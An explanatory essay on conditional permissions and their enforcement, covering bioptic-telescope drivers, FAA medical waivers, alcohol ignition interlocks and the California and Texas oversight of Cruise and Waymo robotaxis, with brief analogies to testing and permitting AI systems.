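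The number of training hours is a poor guide to how well someone will drive, so a state can't rely on requiring more training to speed this up. In *Vision, Training Hours, and Road Testing Results in Bioptic Drivers*, Dougherty, Flom and colleagues (2016) found that candidates with no previous driving experience needed more training and still did worse on the road test. Long training was therefore largely a sign that a candidate was finding it difficult, though the same candidates might have done worse still without it. After the researchers took previous experience into account, no measure of eyesight predicted the test result either, so an authority has to test candidates on the road to find out whether they can drive.

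Advocates also argue that a somewhat higher crash rate should not disqualify anyone. Society licenses 16-year-olds, whose rates are far higher, and La Trobe's researchers accept that American bioptic drivers probably crash less than young novices, though more than other people of their own age and sex. People who lose their licences can also lose their jobs, especially in the country. The National Eye Institute's *Low vision research shifts overdrive* describes an engineer with 20/200 vision who used to walk or cycle but now, with a bioptic telescope and a restricted licence, drives to sites across the United States for an agricultural company. Bioptic Drivers Australia adds that 21% of former drivers suffer from depression, against 8% of current ones. Illness can cause people both to become depressed and to stop driving, so the telescope would not necessarily close that gap, but driving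 has clear practical benefits.

### Passing the eye test and driving safely

A tolerable crash record may justify licensing these drivers, but it doesn't show that the telescope keeps their crash risk down. The telescope may make up for their poor sight, or the acuity standard may be stricter than safety requires, in which case they would drive about as well without it. They spend very little time looking through the telescope, which favours the second explanation. Moharrer and colleagues suggested the same, and the La Trobe team noted that drivers with poor acuity who don't use telescopes seem to have a similar crash risk.

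Many American states license people with poor acuity only if they use a telescope, but the Australian blog reports that some applicants with vision better than 6/24 (20/80 in American terms) received conditional licences that forbade them to use one.

An experiment with passengers comes closest to separating the telescope's effect from its user's abilities. In *Does using a bioptic telescope improve visual recognition of the on-road environment?*, Oberstein, Boon and colleagues (2024) had ten trained users sit in the front passenger seat and call out the signs, traffic lights and hazards they saw, with and without the telescope in random order. On the eye chart, the telescope improved average acuity from about 20/112, well below the usual American standard for driving, to about 20/36, which meets it. In the car, it let them recognise signs at 49 metres instead of 19, which would give a driver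 at 60 km/h about 1.8 seconds more. But it did not increase the share of signs, lights or hazards they recognised. A driver would also have less attention to spare than these passengers, who only had to look and report what they saw.

To test how much harm the blind ring does, Tang and colleagues put 16 bioptic users in a driving simulator, where pedestrians ran across the road for about a second while the participants were reading signs through their telescopes. When a pedestrian was visible only during the look and probably fell within the blind ring, participants detected 69% with both eyes open and 32% with the other eye covered. The eye without the telescope therefore made up for much of the ring, but participants still did better when they were not using the telescope. In *Driving Hazard Detection with a Bioptic Telescope*, Doherty, Peli and Luo (2013) had earlier found that every participant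 detected fewer hazards or reacted more slowly while reading through a telescope.

The simulator was designed to make the pedestrian appear at the worst possible moment. If hazards were equally likely at any time, fewer than 2% would appear while a driver was using the telescope. The true share could be lower, because experienced drivers choose quiet moments to look through it, or higher, because drivers use it when something ahead seems to need attention. No study has yet randomly assigned similar drivers to drive with or without the device and compared their crash rates, so its overall effect on safety is unknown.

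Any authority that relies on an aid can mistakenly test the aid instead of the task. For example, a person who checks an AI system's decisions might catch every planted error in a short trial and still miss real ones on a busy afternoon. An informative test compares the errors that reach the user with and without the check, at the normal pace of work.

### Two kinds of waiver for pilots

American pilots need a medical certificate as well as a licence. A third-class certificate is enough for private flying, while commercial and airline pilots need a second- or first-class one. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Special issuance of medical certificates* gives the Federal Air Surgeon, the FAA's chief doctor, two ways to certify someone who fails the medical standard.

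An Authorization is for conditions that may change, such as heart disease or cancer. It lasts for a set period, after which the pilot must again satisfy the Federal Air Surgeon that he or she can fly without endangering the public. A Statement of Demonstrated Ability, or SODA, is for a stable impairment, such as an amputation or defective colour vision, and does not expire. At later medicals, the examiner only has to confirm that the condition it describes has not got worse.

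The FAA often grants a SODA based on a special medical flight test. Aviation safety inspectors, who are not doctors, conduct the test. They have written guidance for defects of sight, hearing, speech and limbs but also considerable freedom to decide what counts as a pass. A SODA applies to a particular class of certificate, and the FAA can also limit it to certain aircraft or require an aid such as hand controls for the rudder pedals. For applicants who want only a third-class certificate, the Federal Air Surgeon considers both the safety of people in other aircraft and on the ground and the freedom of private pilots to accept reasonable risks to themselves that would be unacceptable in commercial flying.

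The test for deaf pilots shows how closely an authority can fit a test to an impairment. A pilot with normal hearing can hear the engine falter, but a deaf student pilot must show, late in training, that he or she can recognise a loss of engine power from a change in vibration and from the instruments. The FAA's *Are there special medical requirements for the deaf pilot?* lists two other requirements: recognising an approaching stall, when the wings are about to lose lift, from shaking and visual cues, and spotting trouble with retractable landing gear from the warning lights. A pilot who passes receives a second- or third-class certificate and a SODA. The applicant also submits a hearing test to establish the impairment, but only the flight test shows whether he or she can use other senses in place of hearing.

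The pilot does not have to repeat the test unless the FAA has reason to think that the impairment has worsened. The FAA can withdraw either kind of waiver if the condition worsens, if the pilot violates a limitation, makes a false statement or withholds medical information that the agency reasonably needs, or if the pilot's flying would endanger the public. The FAA must explain a withdrawal in a letter. The pilot then has 60 days to ask for a review, and the FAA has another 60 days to answer.

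Each arrangement would suit some bioptic drivers, since albinism is generally stable but macular degeneration can progress. Similarly, an AI model that its developer leaves unchanged keeps the weaknesses it had when tested, while an updated model may have lost old weaknesses and gained new ones. A permission could therefore cover one model version and require a new test for the next. An unchanged model can still fail at work it has never done before. The FAA deals with the equivalent problem for pilots when it limits a waiver to certain aircraft.

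### The accident record of pilots with waivers

*U.S. Statement of Demonstrated Ability Aeromedical Waivers* (Mills and Davis, 2019) matched every FAA medical examination from 2002 to 2011 with the national database of aircraft accidents. About 21,000 pilots, 2% of the total, held a Statement of Demonstrated Ability (SODA). If a pilot's only waiver concerned an abolished eyesight rule, Mills and Davis moved that pilot to the comparison group. The FAA sponsored the study, so it was in effect evaluating its own waivers.

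Pilots had an accident during the validity of 0.70% of third-class certificates with a SODA, compared with 0.52% of all third-class certificates. But the pilots with SODAs were nine years older on average, and accidents become more common with age. Mills and Davis adjusted for age, sex, body mass index, flying experience, recent hours in the air and the length of the certificate. The adjustment for recent flying is an advantage over the crash studies of restricted drivers, none of which measured distance driven. The results are odds ratios, but because accidents are rare, a ratio of 1.5 means that pilots with a SODA had about one and a half times the risk.

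| Certificate and group | Accidents with a SODA | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third class, all SODAs | 131 | 1.12 | 0.94 to 1.34 |
| First and second class, all commercial flying | 40 | 1.45 | 1.06 to 1.99 |
| First and second class, crop dusting | 17 | 1.68 | 1.04 to 2.72 |
| First and second class, other commercial flying | 23 | 1.31 | 0.86 to 1.97 |
| Third class, amputation | 8 | 2.0 | 1.08 to 3.42 |
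| Third class, visual field | 11 | 2.1 | 1.09 to 3.80 |
| Third class, external eye | 6 | 2.5 | 1.05 to 5.27 |
| Third class, bone and joint | 3 | 3.2 | 1.03 to 9.16 |
| Third class, miscellaneous | 8 | 2.9 | 1.22 to 4.96 |
| First and second class, internal eye | 3 | 3.2 | 1.86 to 5.05 |

For private pilots, any extra risk is probably small, and the data are consistent with no extra risk. Colour vision was by far the most common reason for a SODA and had no significant association with accidents.

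Mills and Davis's figures don't firmly support their conclusion that the higher commercial risk is due entirely to crop dusting, which involves flying very low with little room for error. The estimate for other commercial flying is also above 1, and its interval includes almost a doubling of the risk. With 17 accidents in one group and 23 in the other, the study cannot establish that the two kinds of flying differ.

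The results for single impairments are weaker still. The researchers tested 15 conditions in two groups of pilots, so one or two would probably have reached statistical significance by chance. Six did, so some of the associations may be real, but most are based on only a few accidents. The interval for internal eye conditions is also much too narrow for a result based on three accidents. It should run from about 1 to 10, like the interval for bone and joint conditions.

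Mills and Davis read the accident reports to look for a causal link. Government investigators had not blamed the waived impairment for any of the accidents, and it had no apparent connection to most of them. Amputation may have been an exception. In four of the eight accidents involving amputees, the pilot had lost control on the runway or veered off it, whereas such accidents make up about 20% of the total for these types of aircraft. Mills and Davis reported a 3.4% probability of a difference this large arising by chance. Their method is unreliable for so few cases, and an exact calculation gives 5.6% for four or more out of eight. This suggests a link, but an authority would want more evidence before changing the rules for amputees.

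The records also contain errors. Pilots or their examiners enter the SODA's serial number at each medical, and the certification system does not catch mistakes. Mills and Davis found thousands of impossible numbers. If an authority cannot reliably tell from its records who holds a waiver, or for what, it will have difficulty checking whether the waivers are working.

Time-limited waivers have done at least as well. Mills and Davis had earlier found that private pilots with Authorizations had lower odds of an accident than those without them, while commercial pilots had about the same odds with or without one. Repeated examinations may have removed pilots whose health was failing. People willing to go through the process every time may also be more careful than average.

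A flight test covers only what happens during the flight. Mills and Davis suggested that some of the tests may ensure safety in normal conditions but not in harder ones, such as crop dusting or regaining control after a bad landing. An inspector can ask for a simulated engine failure but cannot safely arrange a landing that has already gone wrong. Retakes also weaken the evidence. One of the amputees who lost control on landing had needed three attempts to pass the flight test. That pilot may have learned from the failures, but a pilot who learns nothing and has a 50% chance of passing each time still has a 7 in 8 chance of passing within three attempts.

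## Alcohol interlocks in cars

Licensing authorities mostly trust restricted drivers and pilots to keep to their conditions between reviews. They trust people with drink-driving convictions less, and often let them drive only a car with an alcohol interlock, a breath tester that stops the engine from starting if the driver has been drinking. The interlock enforces a limit on when the person may drive and records attempts to break it. It isn't a compensating aid like glasses, because it doesn't help a drunk person drive better.

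### How an interlock works

In New South Wales, Australia, the driver blows into the interlock before starting the car. At a blood alcohol concentration of 0.02% or more, the engine won't start. Between 0.01% and 0.019%, it starts but the interlock displays a warning. At random intervals during the drive, the interlock signals for another test, and the driver has several minutes to pull over, switch off the engine and blow again. Every two months, or every three in remote areas, the driver takes the car to a service provider, which downloads the results and checks for tampering. If the provider finds tampering, the state's transport agency issues a breach. Sara Rahman of BOCSAR, the state's crime statistics bureau, describes this process in *The effectiveness of alcohol interlocks in reducing repeat drink driving and improving road safety* (2022).

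Several of these steps are meant to prevent cheating. *Effectiveness of Ignition Interlocks for Preventing Alcohol-Impaired Driving and Alcohol-Related Crashes* (Elder, Voas and colleagues, 2011) reports that the first breath-based interlock, introduced in 1970, lacked such protections. In the 1990s, manufacturers added the random retests, which can catch a driver who drinks after setting off or gets a sober friend to start the car. Many devices now have a camera that shows who gave the sample, and the log includes signs of tampering.

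Offenders seem to find it easier to drive without an interlock than to cheat one. Of the 243 breaches New South Wales recorded between February 2015 and April 2020, 199 involved driving without an interlock installed. Only 38 involved another person's breath or a device that was broken or bypassed, although the count would exclude anyone who cheated without being caught.

### Reoffending while the device is in the car

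The best evidence comes from a trial in Maryland. It was the only randomised trial among the 11 controlled studies in Cochrane's 2004 review, *Alcohol ignition interlocks may stop repeat drink driving offences*. The participants were repeat drink-drivers who had regained their licences. Half entered an interlock programme for a year, while the others received the usual licence restriction, which banned them from driving with any alcohol in their blood. During that year, 17 of the 698 drivers in the interlock group reoffended, compared with 46 of the 689 in the control group, according to the New Zealand Ministry of Justice's *Alcohol Ignition Interlocks*. This is a reduction of 64% (95% confidence interval 37% to 79%).

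Only 64% of the eligible drivers in the interlock group had the device installed. If the others reoffended as often as the control group, even a perfect device would have reduced offences by only about 64%, which is what the trial found.

Elder and colleagues reviewed interlocks for the Community Guide, a US series on public health measures. In the nine non-randomised studies they took from Cochrane, drivers with interlocks had a median re-arrest rate 75% lower than that of drivers without them, most of whom had suspended licences. The interlock drivers tended to be older and have higher incomes, and cautious people may be more willing to accept the device. But the interlock drivers' re-arrest rate rose sharply once the devices were removed, which a stable difference in character cannot explain.

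New South Wales at first ordered interlocks for first-time offenders only if they had a blood alcohol reading of at least 0.15%. In her evaluation, Rahman compared drivers just above that threshold with those just below it, because the two groups were otherwise similar. She estimated that drink-driving fell by 11 percentage points, or 86%, during the interlock period among those who took up the device.

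That estimate is probably too high. In the same evaluation, only 3.3% of offenders with readings between 0.12% and 0.15% reoffended during the period, which is hard to reconcile with a fall of 11 points. Offenders just over the threshold had also reoffended less than those just under it before the programme existed, perhaps because they faced heavier penalties. Rahman's second method is more persuasive. She compared how reoffending changed among all eligible offenders and among ineligible ones after the programme began, and found that the programme had cut reoffending within five years by 43%. This result covers everyone who was eligible, including the 44% who never started the programme.

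The newest evaluation is Blom's *Evaluating the Effectiveness of an Alcohol Ignition Interlock Program* (2026), a Dutch doctoral thesis. Offenders who chose a five-year suspension over an interlock reoffended about ten times as often as those with the device. Some of that gap may reflect existing differences between offenders who were willing to have an interlock and those who weren't, since they chose for themselves.

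### Offenders who never install one

Many offenders never install the interlock the law requires. Auditors for the Washington State Legislature found that only 41% of drivers required to install one did so. The rate was 30% among the lowest earners and 74% among the highest. In the programmes that Elder and colleagues reviewed, participation ranged from less than 1% to 64%, with a median of 13%. The range is wide partly because some studies counted everyone eligible and others counted only those who had received an offer.

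Low installation rates greatly reduce the effect of a good device. If 41% of offenders install an interlock that prevents three-quarters of their repeat offences, and everyone is equally likely to reoffend, total reoffending falls by only about 31%. It falls by less if the most dangerous drivers avoid the device. In New South Wales, only 43% of the most serious repeat offenders started the programme, compared with 56% of all eligible offenders.

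Some offenders cannot afford an interlock. Others prefer to wait out a licence suspension, and many of them drive anyway. In several American programmes, an offender could avoid the interlock by claiming not to own a car, then drive one registered to somebody else.

Participation rises when the alternative is worse or a court supervises the order. Elder and colleagues describe a programme that let offenders choose between an interlock and home arrest with electronic monitoring, and about two-thirds chose the interlock. The European Transport Safety Council's *Alcohol interlock programme ‘effective’ in Michigan* (2015) reports that 97% of offenders in a Michigan programme for repeat offenders complied with the court's order to install an interlock.

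### When the device comes off

The benefit in the first Maryland trial disappeared after the interlock year. The former interlock group reoffended at 1.33 times the control group's rate, but the interval ran from 0.72 to 2.46, so the trial was too small to rule out some lasting benefit. In Elder and colleagues' nine studies, the median re-arrest rate after removal was only 7% below the comparison group's.

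A study of 300 Canadian offenders suggests why. They triggered fewer lockouts over time, but blood, hair and urine samples showed that they were drinking as much as before. *Enhancing the Use of Vehicle Alcohol Interlocks With Emerging Technology*, which describes the study, concludes that they had rearranged their drinking around their driving. They had less reason to do this once the interlocks were removed.

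Some later programmes had longer-lasting effects. A second Maryland trial randomly assigned 1,927 drivers and kept the interlock restriction in place for two years. Blueprints' *Maryland Ignition Interlock License Restriction* reports that the interlock group's rate of alcohol-related offences was 36% lower during the restriction and 32% lower in the two years after it. In New South Wales, Rahman also found a modest reduction after the interlocks were removed, but it was no longer statistically significant when she excluded the offenders closest to the 0.15% threshold.

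Blom found that long-term reoffending was more than 50% lower among participants in the Dutch interlock programme than among comparable offenders who had received only criminal penalties. The programme combined at least two years of interlock use with individual feedback and education, so the interlock may explain only part of the difference. The comparison group had also never been offered the programme, so it probably included people who would have refused an interlock, which would make the programme look more effective than it was.

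Another approach, compliance-based removal, keeps the interlock in the car until the driver has a clean record. By 2023, 33 states and the District of Columbia had adopted it, according to *Impact of Compliance-Based Removal Laws on Alcohol-Impaired Driving Recidivism* (2023) from GHSA, the association of American state highway safety offices. Depending on the state, violations that extend the term include trying to start the car after drinking, missing a retest or service visit, covering the camera, and driving another car without an interlock. New South Wales requires six months without a positive test, and drivers whose device has detected an attempt to drink and drive must also have a doctor assess their fitness to drive.

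A driver could get a clean record by leaving the car parked for those months, so Elder and colleagues recommend checking the odometer or requiring a minimum number of breath tests. Even a clean record from regular driving is of limited use in predicting later behavior, because the Canadian offenders learned to avoid lockouts without drinking less. Florida instead uses the log to order alcohol treatment after three violations.

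GHSA's study compared two states with compliance-based removal, Tennessee and Washington, with two without it, Arkansas and Iowa. After installation, 1.7% of offenders in Tennessee and 3.7% in Washington were arrested again, compared with 5.6% in Arkansas and 6.0% in Iowa. Four states are too few to separate the effect of the removal rule from other differences between them, and only about a third of offenders had a usable installation record. An interlock manufacturer also paid for the study. When the researchers counted extended interlock terms as reoffending too, Washington had the highest rate of the four, at 63%. But its law is meant to extend terms, so this measure makes any state that enforces the rule look worse.

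### Crashes and deaths

Drivers with interlocks crash more than drivers with suspended licences, probably because they can drive legally and so drive more. In Quebec, first-time offenders with the device had 3.6 times the total crash rate of suspended drivers, and repeat offenders had 2.2 times the rate. Their rate of single-vehicle crashes at night, which often involve alcohol, was not significantly different from that of suspended drivers. In California, interlock users also crashed more than the comparison group, but about as often as the general driving population. Whether an interlock adds risk therefore depends on whether the driver would otherwise have stayed off the road.

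Studies of state laws include everyone on the road. *State alcohol ignition interlock laws and fatal crashes* (Teoh, Fell and colleagues, 2021) counted drivers over the 0.08% limit in fatal crashes across the United States, except California, from 2001 to 2019. The study adjusted for the number of drivers in fatal crashes that involved no impaired driver, because safer cars and changes in traffic affect both groups. Laws requiring interlocks for all offenders were associated with 26% fewer impaired drivers in fatal crashes, compared with no interlock law. The reduction was 20% for laws covering repeat offenders and those with very high readings, and 9% for laws covering only repeat offenders.

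Other studies found smaller effects. In *Impact of State Ignition Interlock Laws on Alcohol-Involved Crash Deaths* (2016), Kaufman and Wiebe examined 18 states that made interlocks mandatory for all drink-driving convictions and found 15% fewer alcohol-related deaths. This was 0.8 fewer deaths per 100,000 people, with a confidence interval of 0.1 to 1.5 according to a later review, *Motor Vehicle Safety*. McGinty and colleagues (2017), as summarised by Teoh and colleagues, found a 7% decline in fatal crashes involving a driver over the limit.

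The devices alone could hardly produce a 26% reduction. Elder and colleagues estimate that 35% to 40% of drinking drivers who die in crashes have at least one earlier drink-driving offence. If 40% have an earlier offence, 41% of those have an interlock, as in Washington, and the interlock prevents three-quarters of their fatal crashes, the total would fall by about 12%. Even that estimate is high, because many of the earlier offences are so old that any interlock would have been removed. Teoh and colleagues suggest that the prospect of an interlock may also deter people who have never been arrested. Differences in police enforcement, which they could not measure, may account for some of the rest.

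In 2023, GHSA counted 35 states with interlock laws covering all offenders. Since 2019, California has required interlocks for repeat offenders and drivers who injure someone, but a bill to extend the requirement to every first-time offender failed in 2026, as Police1's *Calif. passes bills to harshen DUI penalties* (2026) reported.

### What the breath test misses

An interlock measures only alcohol, so the car will start for a sober driver who is exhausted or has taken another drug. Early developers tried to measure driving ability more directly with Quick Key, a prototype that tested reaction time. People's performance varied so much that the test failed many sober drivers, and later devices tested for alcohol instead. Developers of AI systems face a similar choice, because poor judgement is much harder for software to detect than a forbidden action.

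The device also does not prevent an offender from driving another car. Elder and colleagues cite evidence that access to a second vehicle did not greatly reduce the benefit, perhaps because people mostly drive the car they own. But the breaches in New South Wales show that some offenders drive without the device.

### Benefits and costs of machine enforcement

A restriction printed on a licence works only if the driver obeys it or a police officer happens to check. In the first Maryland trial, drivers in the control group, who had a printed ban on drinking before driving, reoffended almost three times as often as those in the interlock programme. An interlock requires a breath test before every trip in the car it is fitted to. It also gives the authority a record of attempted violations, and authorities have almost no such records for daylight and speed restrictions. *In-Car Breathalyzers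 Prevented 5.7 Million Drunk Driving Attempts Since 2006* (2026), by the campaign group Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD), uses these interlock records, although one person trying repeatedly to start a car could account for several of the attempts it counts.

In Washington State, an interlock costs about $2,700 a year, and fines and insurance can bring the total to $5,000. Half of the drivers who must install one earn less than $28,000. The state offers financial help, but the auditors found that it reaches few people. An interlock is stronger enforcement than a printed restriction, which costs the driver almost nothing, but the expense gives poor drivers a reason to avoid installing one.

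The driver also gives up privacy. A camera may film each test, and a private company downloads the results. In New South Wales, the transport agency lists attempts to drink and drive in a letter that the driver must take to a doctor. Anyone else who uses the car has to pass the breath test too. The Dutch programme ended in 2016 after legal objections that it was disproportionate and punished people twice for the same offence.

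An interlock can also block someone who is fit to drive. American interlocks are usually set at 0.02%, a quarter of the general legal limit in most states, so they stop some drivers who are under the general limit. A person with lung disease may be unable to blow hard enough to give a sample. New South Wales can exempt such a driver if modifying the device is impractical, but the driver serves a longer ban instead.

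## Self-driving taxis with limits on where and when they run

In a self-driving taxi, software drives the car, so the company can program the permission's limits into the same software. An alcohol interlock controls only whether the engine starts and leaves the driving to a person. The software can keep a taxi on its permitted streets, whereas a driver with a failing memory might forget where they end. But a company can program only limits that the software can detect. Most of the problems in California and Texas have come from situations inside the permitted area that the cars handled badly, such as closed lanes and stopped school buses.

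### How California permits a driverless taxi

Two agencies regulate robotaxi companies in California. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the vehicles may use public roads and on what conditions. The Public Utilities Commission regulates paid passenger services and reviews each company's passenger safety plan. The DMV rewrote its rules in April 2026, but the Commission's requirements stayed the same, according to the law firm Covington (2026).

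The California DMV grants permission in stages. A company first tests with a safety driver behind the wheel, then with nobody there, and can then apply for a deployment permit, which it needs before it can charge for rides. The new rules require 50,000 miles of testing at each stage for ordinary cars (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). The company must also submit a safety case, a structured argument that its vehicles, software and operations are safe.

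The 50,000-mile minimum is small. In October 2025, NHTSA said Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, was driving about two million miles a week. At that rate, its fleet covers 50,000 miles in just over four hours. Testing over that distance can expose crude failures but may miss rare ones. Few companies have reached deployment. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) counts 36 companies with a permit to test with a driver, but only three that had ever received a permit for driverless deployment.

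Each permit depends on an operational design domain, meaning the conditions for which the developer designed the driving system. The definition in NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) includes limits on geography, weather, time of day and type of road. The company describes the domain to the DMV, and the DMV's approval makes it a condition of the permit. Unlike a driver whose licence is restricted because of poor night vision, the company drafts its own restrictions, and it has to apply again whenever it wants to operate beyond them.

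On 21 November 2025, for example, the DMV approved a larger domain for Waymo that included San Diego and Sacramento, along with a new vehicle, the Ojai. Waymo then submitted *Advice Letter 0004*, asking the California Public Utilities Commission to approve an updated passenger safety plan. The Commission approved it on 14 August 2026, nearly nine months after the DMV's decision (*Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026).

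### From empty streets at night to freeways

The first deployment permits were much narrower. In September 2021, the DMV allowed Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, to run driverless cars on surface streets in parts of San Francisco between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. The cars could go no faster than 30 mph and could drive in light rain and light fog, but nothing heavier. Waymo's permit let it operate in parts of San Francisco and San Mateo counties at any hour, in rain and light fog, and on roads with speed limits of up to 65 mph, but at first only with a safety driver.

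Cruise was limited to night hours so that its cars would meet less traffic. The limits on both Cruise and Waymo were later loosened. Cruise won approval for driverless taxis in June 2022, The Drive reported. In August 2023, the Commission let both companies charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours. Waymo opened freeway trips to riders in Los Angeles in November 2025.

### Cruise in 2023

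San Francisco had been complaining about driverless cars for months before the August decision. In January 2023, the county's transportation authority asked the Commission to reject Waymo's request to operate commercially across the city. It cited emergency calls about driverless cars that had stopped in traffic lanes, some for several minutes and others for hours. The authority thought the true number of stops was much higher, because most of the reports came from late at night, when few people were around to notice. The restriction to night hours had kept Cruise's cars out of heavy traffic, but it had probably also hidden some of their failures.

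Within days of the approval, Cruise's cars had blocked emergency crews and frozen at junctions, and one had collided with a fire engine. The DMV only had formal power to suspend or revoke the permit, but it instead asked Cruise to halve its fleet. Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 by night. The cut gave the DMV time to investigate but didn't compensate for any weakness in the cars. A fleet half the size should have about half as many incidents, with each car as likely to fail as before.

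About six weeks later, on 2 October, a hit-and-run driver threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, with her underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet.

On 24 October 2023, the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). Its two main grounds were that the vehicles were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information about its technology (Auto Dealer Today, *California DMV Suspends Cruise Permits*, 2023). Cruise could still test with a safety driver (CBS News, *California DMV suspends permits for Cruise driverless robotaxis*), which in effect made the driver a required compensating aid.

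The charge of misrepresentation concerned a video that Cruise showed DMV officials. According to the DMV, the video ended when the car first stopped, and its officials learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise replied that it had shared the material promptly. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, concluded in January 2024 that staff had meant to show regulators the whole video, but that poor internet connections had probably prevented some officials from seeing it properly. Staff who knew about the dragging did not mention it. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false crash report that left out the dragging.

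Whichever account of the meeting is right, the DMV had no independent footage and depended on Cruise to tell it what had happened. The DMV's rules also required crash reports only for vehicles on testing permits, so a company that had reached deployment had to give the DMV less information than one still testing, although federal rules did require crash reports. The DMV learned about stalled cars from social media and the news.

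Cruise never regained its driverless permits, and General Motors later closed the taxi service. The DMV had earlier been more lenient with another company, Pony.ai. It withdrew permission after one of Pony.ai's driverless test cars hit a road divider and a sign in October 2021, but later let the company return with safety drivers. Federal investigators had traced that crash to small rounding errors that shut down the driving software. Regulators can grant a conditional permission much more easily when the problem is a specific fault with a known repair than when they doubt that the company is telling the truth.

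### The rules since April 2026

Under the 2026 rules, the DMV can order a company to run fewer cars, operate for fewer hours, stay out of certain areas or types of road, avoid certain weather, or put a safety driver back in the car. Previously, it had to choose between a suspension and an informal request, like the one Cruise accepted when it cut its fleet. The company can ask the DMV to lift the restriction by submitting data on how it has dealt with the problem.

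Companies must now report crashes under every type of permit. They must also report their total mileage, system failures and every case in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to move it. For each of these stops, they must report how long it lasted and whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle. In return, the DMV no longer requires them to report disengagements, which occur when the self-driving mode switches off or a safety driver takes over.

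A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 shows why the DMV wanted data on stalled cars. With traffic lights out, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or longer 1,593 times. Emergency dispatchers phoned the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. Companies must now answer such calls within 30 seconds. Local emergency officials can also declare an area off limits, and the company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave.

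Police officers can now issue a "notice of noncompliance" when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The company must forward it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks the incident as dangerous. The police don't have to send the DMV a copy, so the agency again depends on the company to pass on evidence against itself. A notice also carries no set penalty. Philip Koopman, a researcher on the safety of self-driving cars, told ABC7 News in *Driverless cars can now get citations* that a fine of a few hundred dollars would mean little to a big company. He cares more about what happens after the notices are counted.

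### Waymo loses the freeways

The DMV used its new powers in November 2026. American Bazaar (2026) reported that Waymo had already identified 13 cases in April and May in which its cars drove into freeway sections closed for construction. In some situations, the software failed to detect the closure signs or prioritized avoiding other hazards. Waymo stopped using freeways in May and returned to them in late July, after updating the software.

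The problem recurred between 1 October and 9 November, when Waymo's cars entered closed lanes another 11 times, according to recall papers described by Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Another car tried to overtake police vehicles that were slowing traffic on a freeway, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane entries. The DMV nonetheless called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" because construction crews were working in the closed areas. It barred the company from every freeway in the state from 11 November. Waymo then suspended freeway trips in its other markets too. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

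The ban covers freeways entirely, rather than just closed lanes, for good reason. Waymo's cars were already prohibited from entering closed lanes, but they did so because they did not reliably recognise closures. Freeways are on the map, so the software can avoid them without recognising anything new.

*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that to regain freeway access, Waymo has to show the DMV that its vehicles can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations in their operational design domain. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes a DMV spokesman saying that the November incidents followed earlier restrictions and corrective actions. The summer's update was evidently not enough. To be confident that the next update works, the DMV would need to see it handle many closures, including layouts that Waymo's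 engineers had not prepared it for.

### School buses in Austin

In Texas, drivers must stop when a school bus has its red lights flashing to pick up or drop off children, and wait until it has finished. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars often stopped but then drove on too early.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's explanation. The driving software includes a feature that keeps cars from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the software predicted the movements of other road users. After that, it sometimes treated a waiting Waymo as blocking the school bus and moved the car while the bus's stop arm was still out. Cruise's car had also moved when it should have stayed still, because of a function meant to get it out of the way. San Francisco had mostly complained about cars that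 stopped and wouldn't move, so a company that fixes one problem needs to test for the other.

In a letter on 5 November, Waymo assured the Austin school district that updates were in place. Two weeks later, the district's lawyers replied in *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (Austin ISD, 2025) that cameras on the district's buses had recorded 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. Five had happened after Waymo's letter. In one of the 19, a car drove past the bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road.

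The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it had made deeper changes to the software and could guarantee that the cars would obey the law. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had stopped driving during those hours or planned to. Waymo refused to stop.

The five late violations are weaker evidence against the fix than the district thought, because Waymo installed the update car by car between 5 and 17 November and some of the five may have involved cars that did not have it yet. The gradual installation cannot explain the later incidents, however. The district reported another incident on 1 December and had documented 23 by late January, according to Education Week (2026). Texas Tribune (2026) reported that, by early March, the district had issued 25 tickets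 since August.

Waymo filed a recall of the software on 10 December, covering 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the update. The company linked only 12 citations to the fault, fewer than the violations Austin had recorded by then, so the cars may also have been passing buses for other reasons.

On the morning of January 12, an empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus on East Oltorf Street. The car prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. This is the preliminary account in the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The software had stopped the car correctly, but the person meant to help when it was uncertain gave the wrong answer. Five human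 drivers also passed the bus.

### Should Waymo have stopped during school hours?

The district argued that children were at risk and that nobody had shown the fix worked. A limit on hours would not depend on the software recognising a bus or on a remote assistant answering correctly. Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the school district's police, told the Texas Tribune that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, but "the Waymos were not learning". Every car in Waymo's fleet runs the same software, so they all keep the same fault until engineers correct it, but a correction that works can reach the whole fleet in under two weeks.

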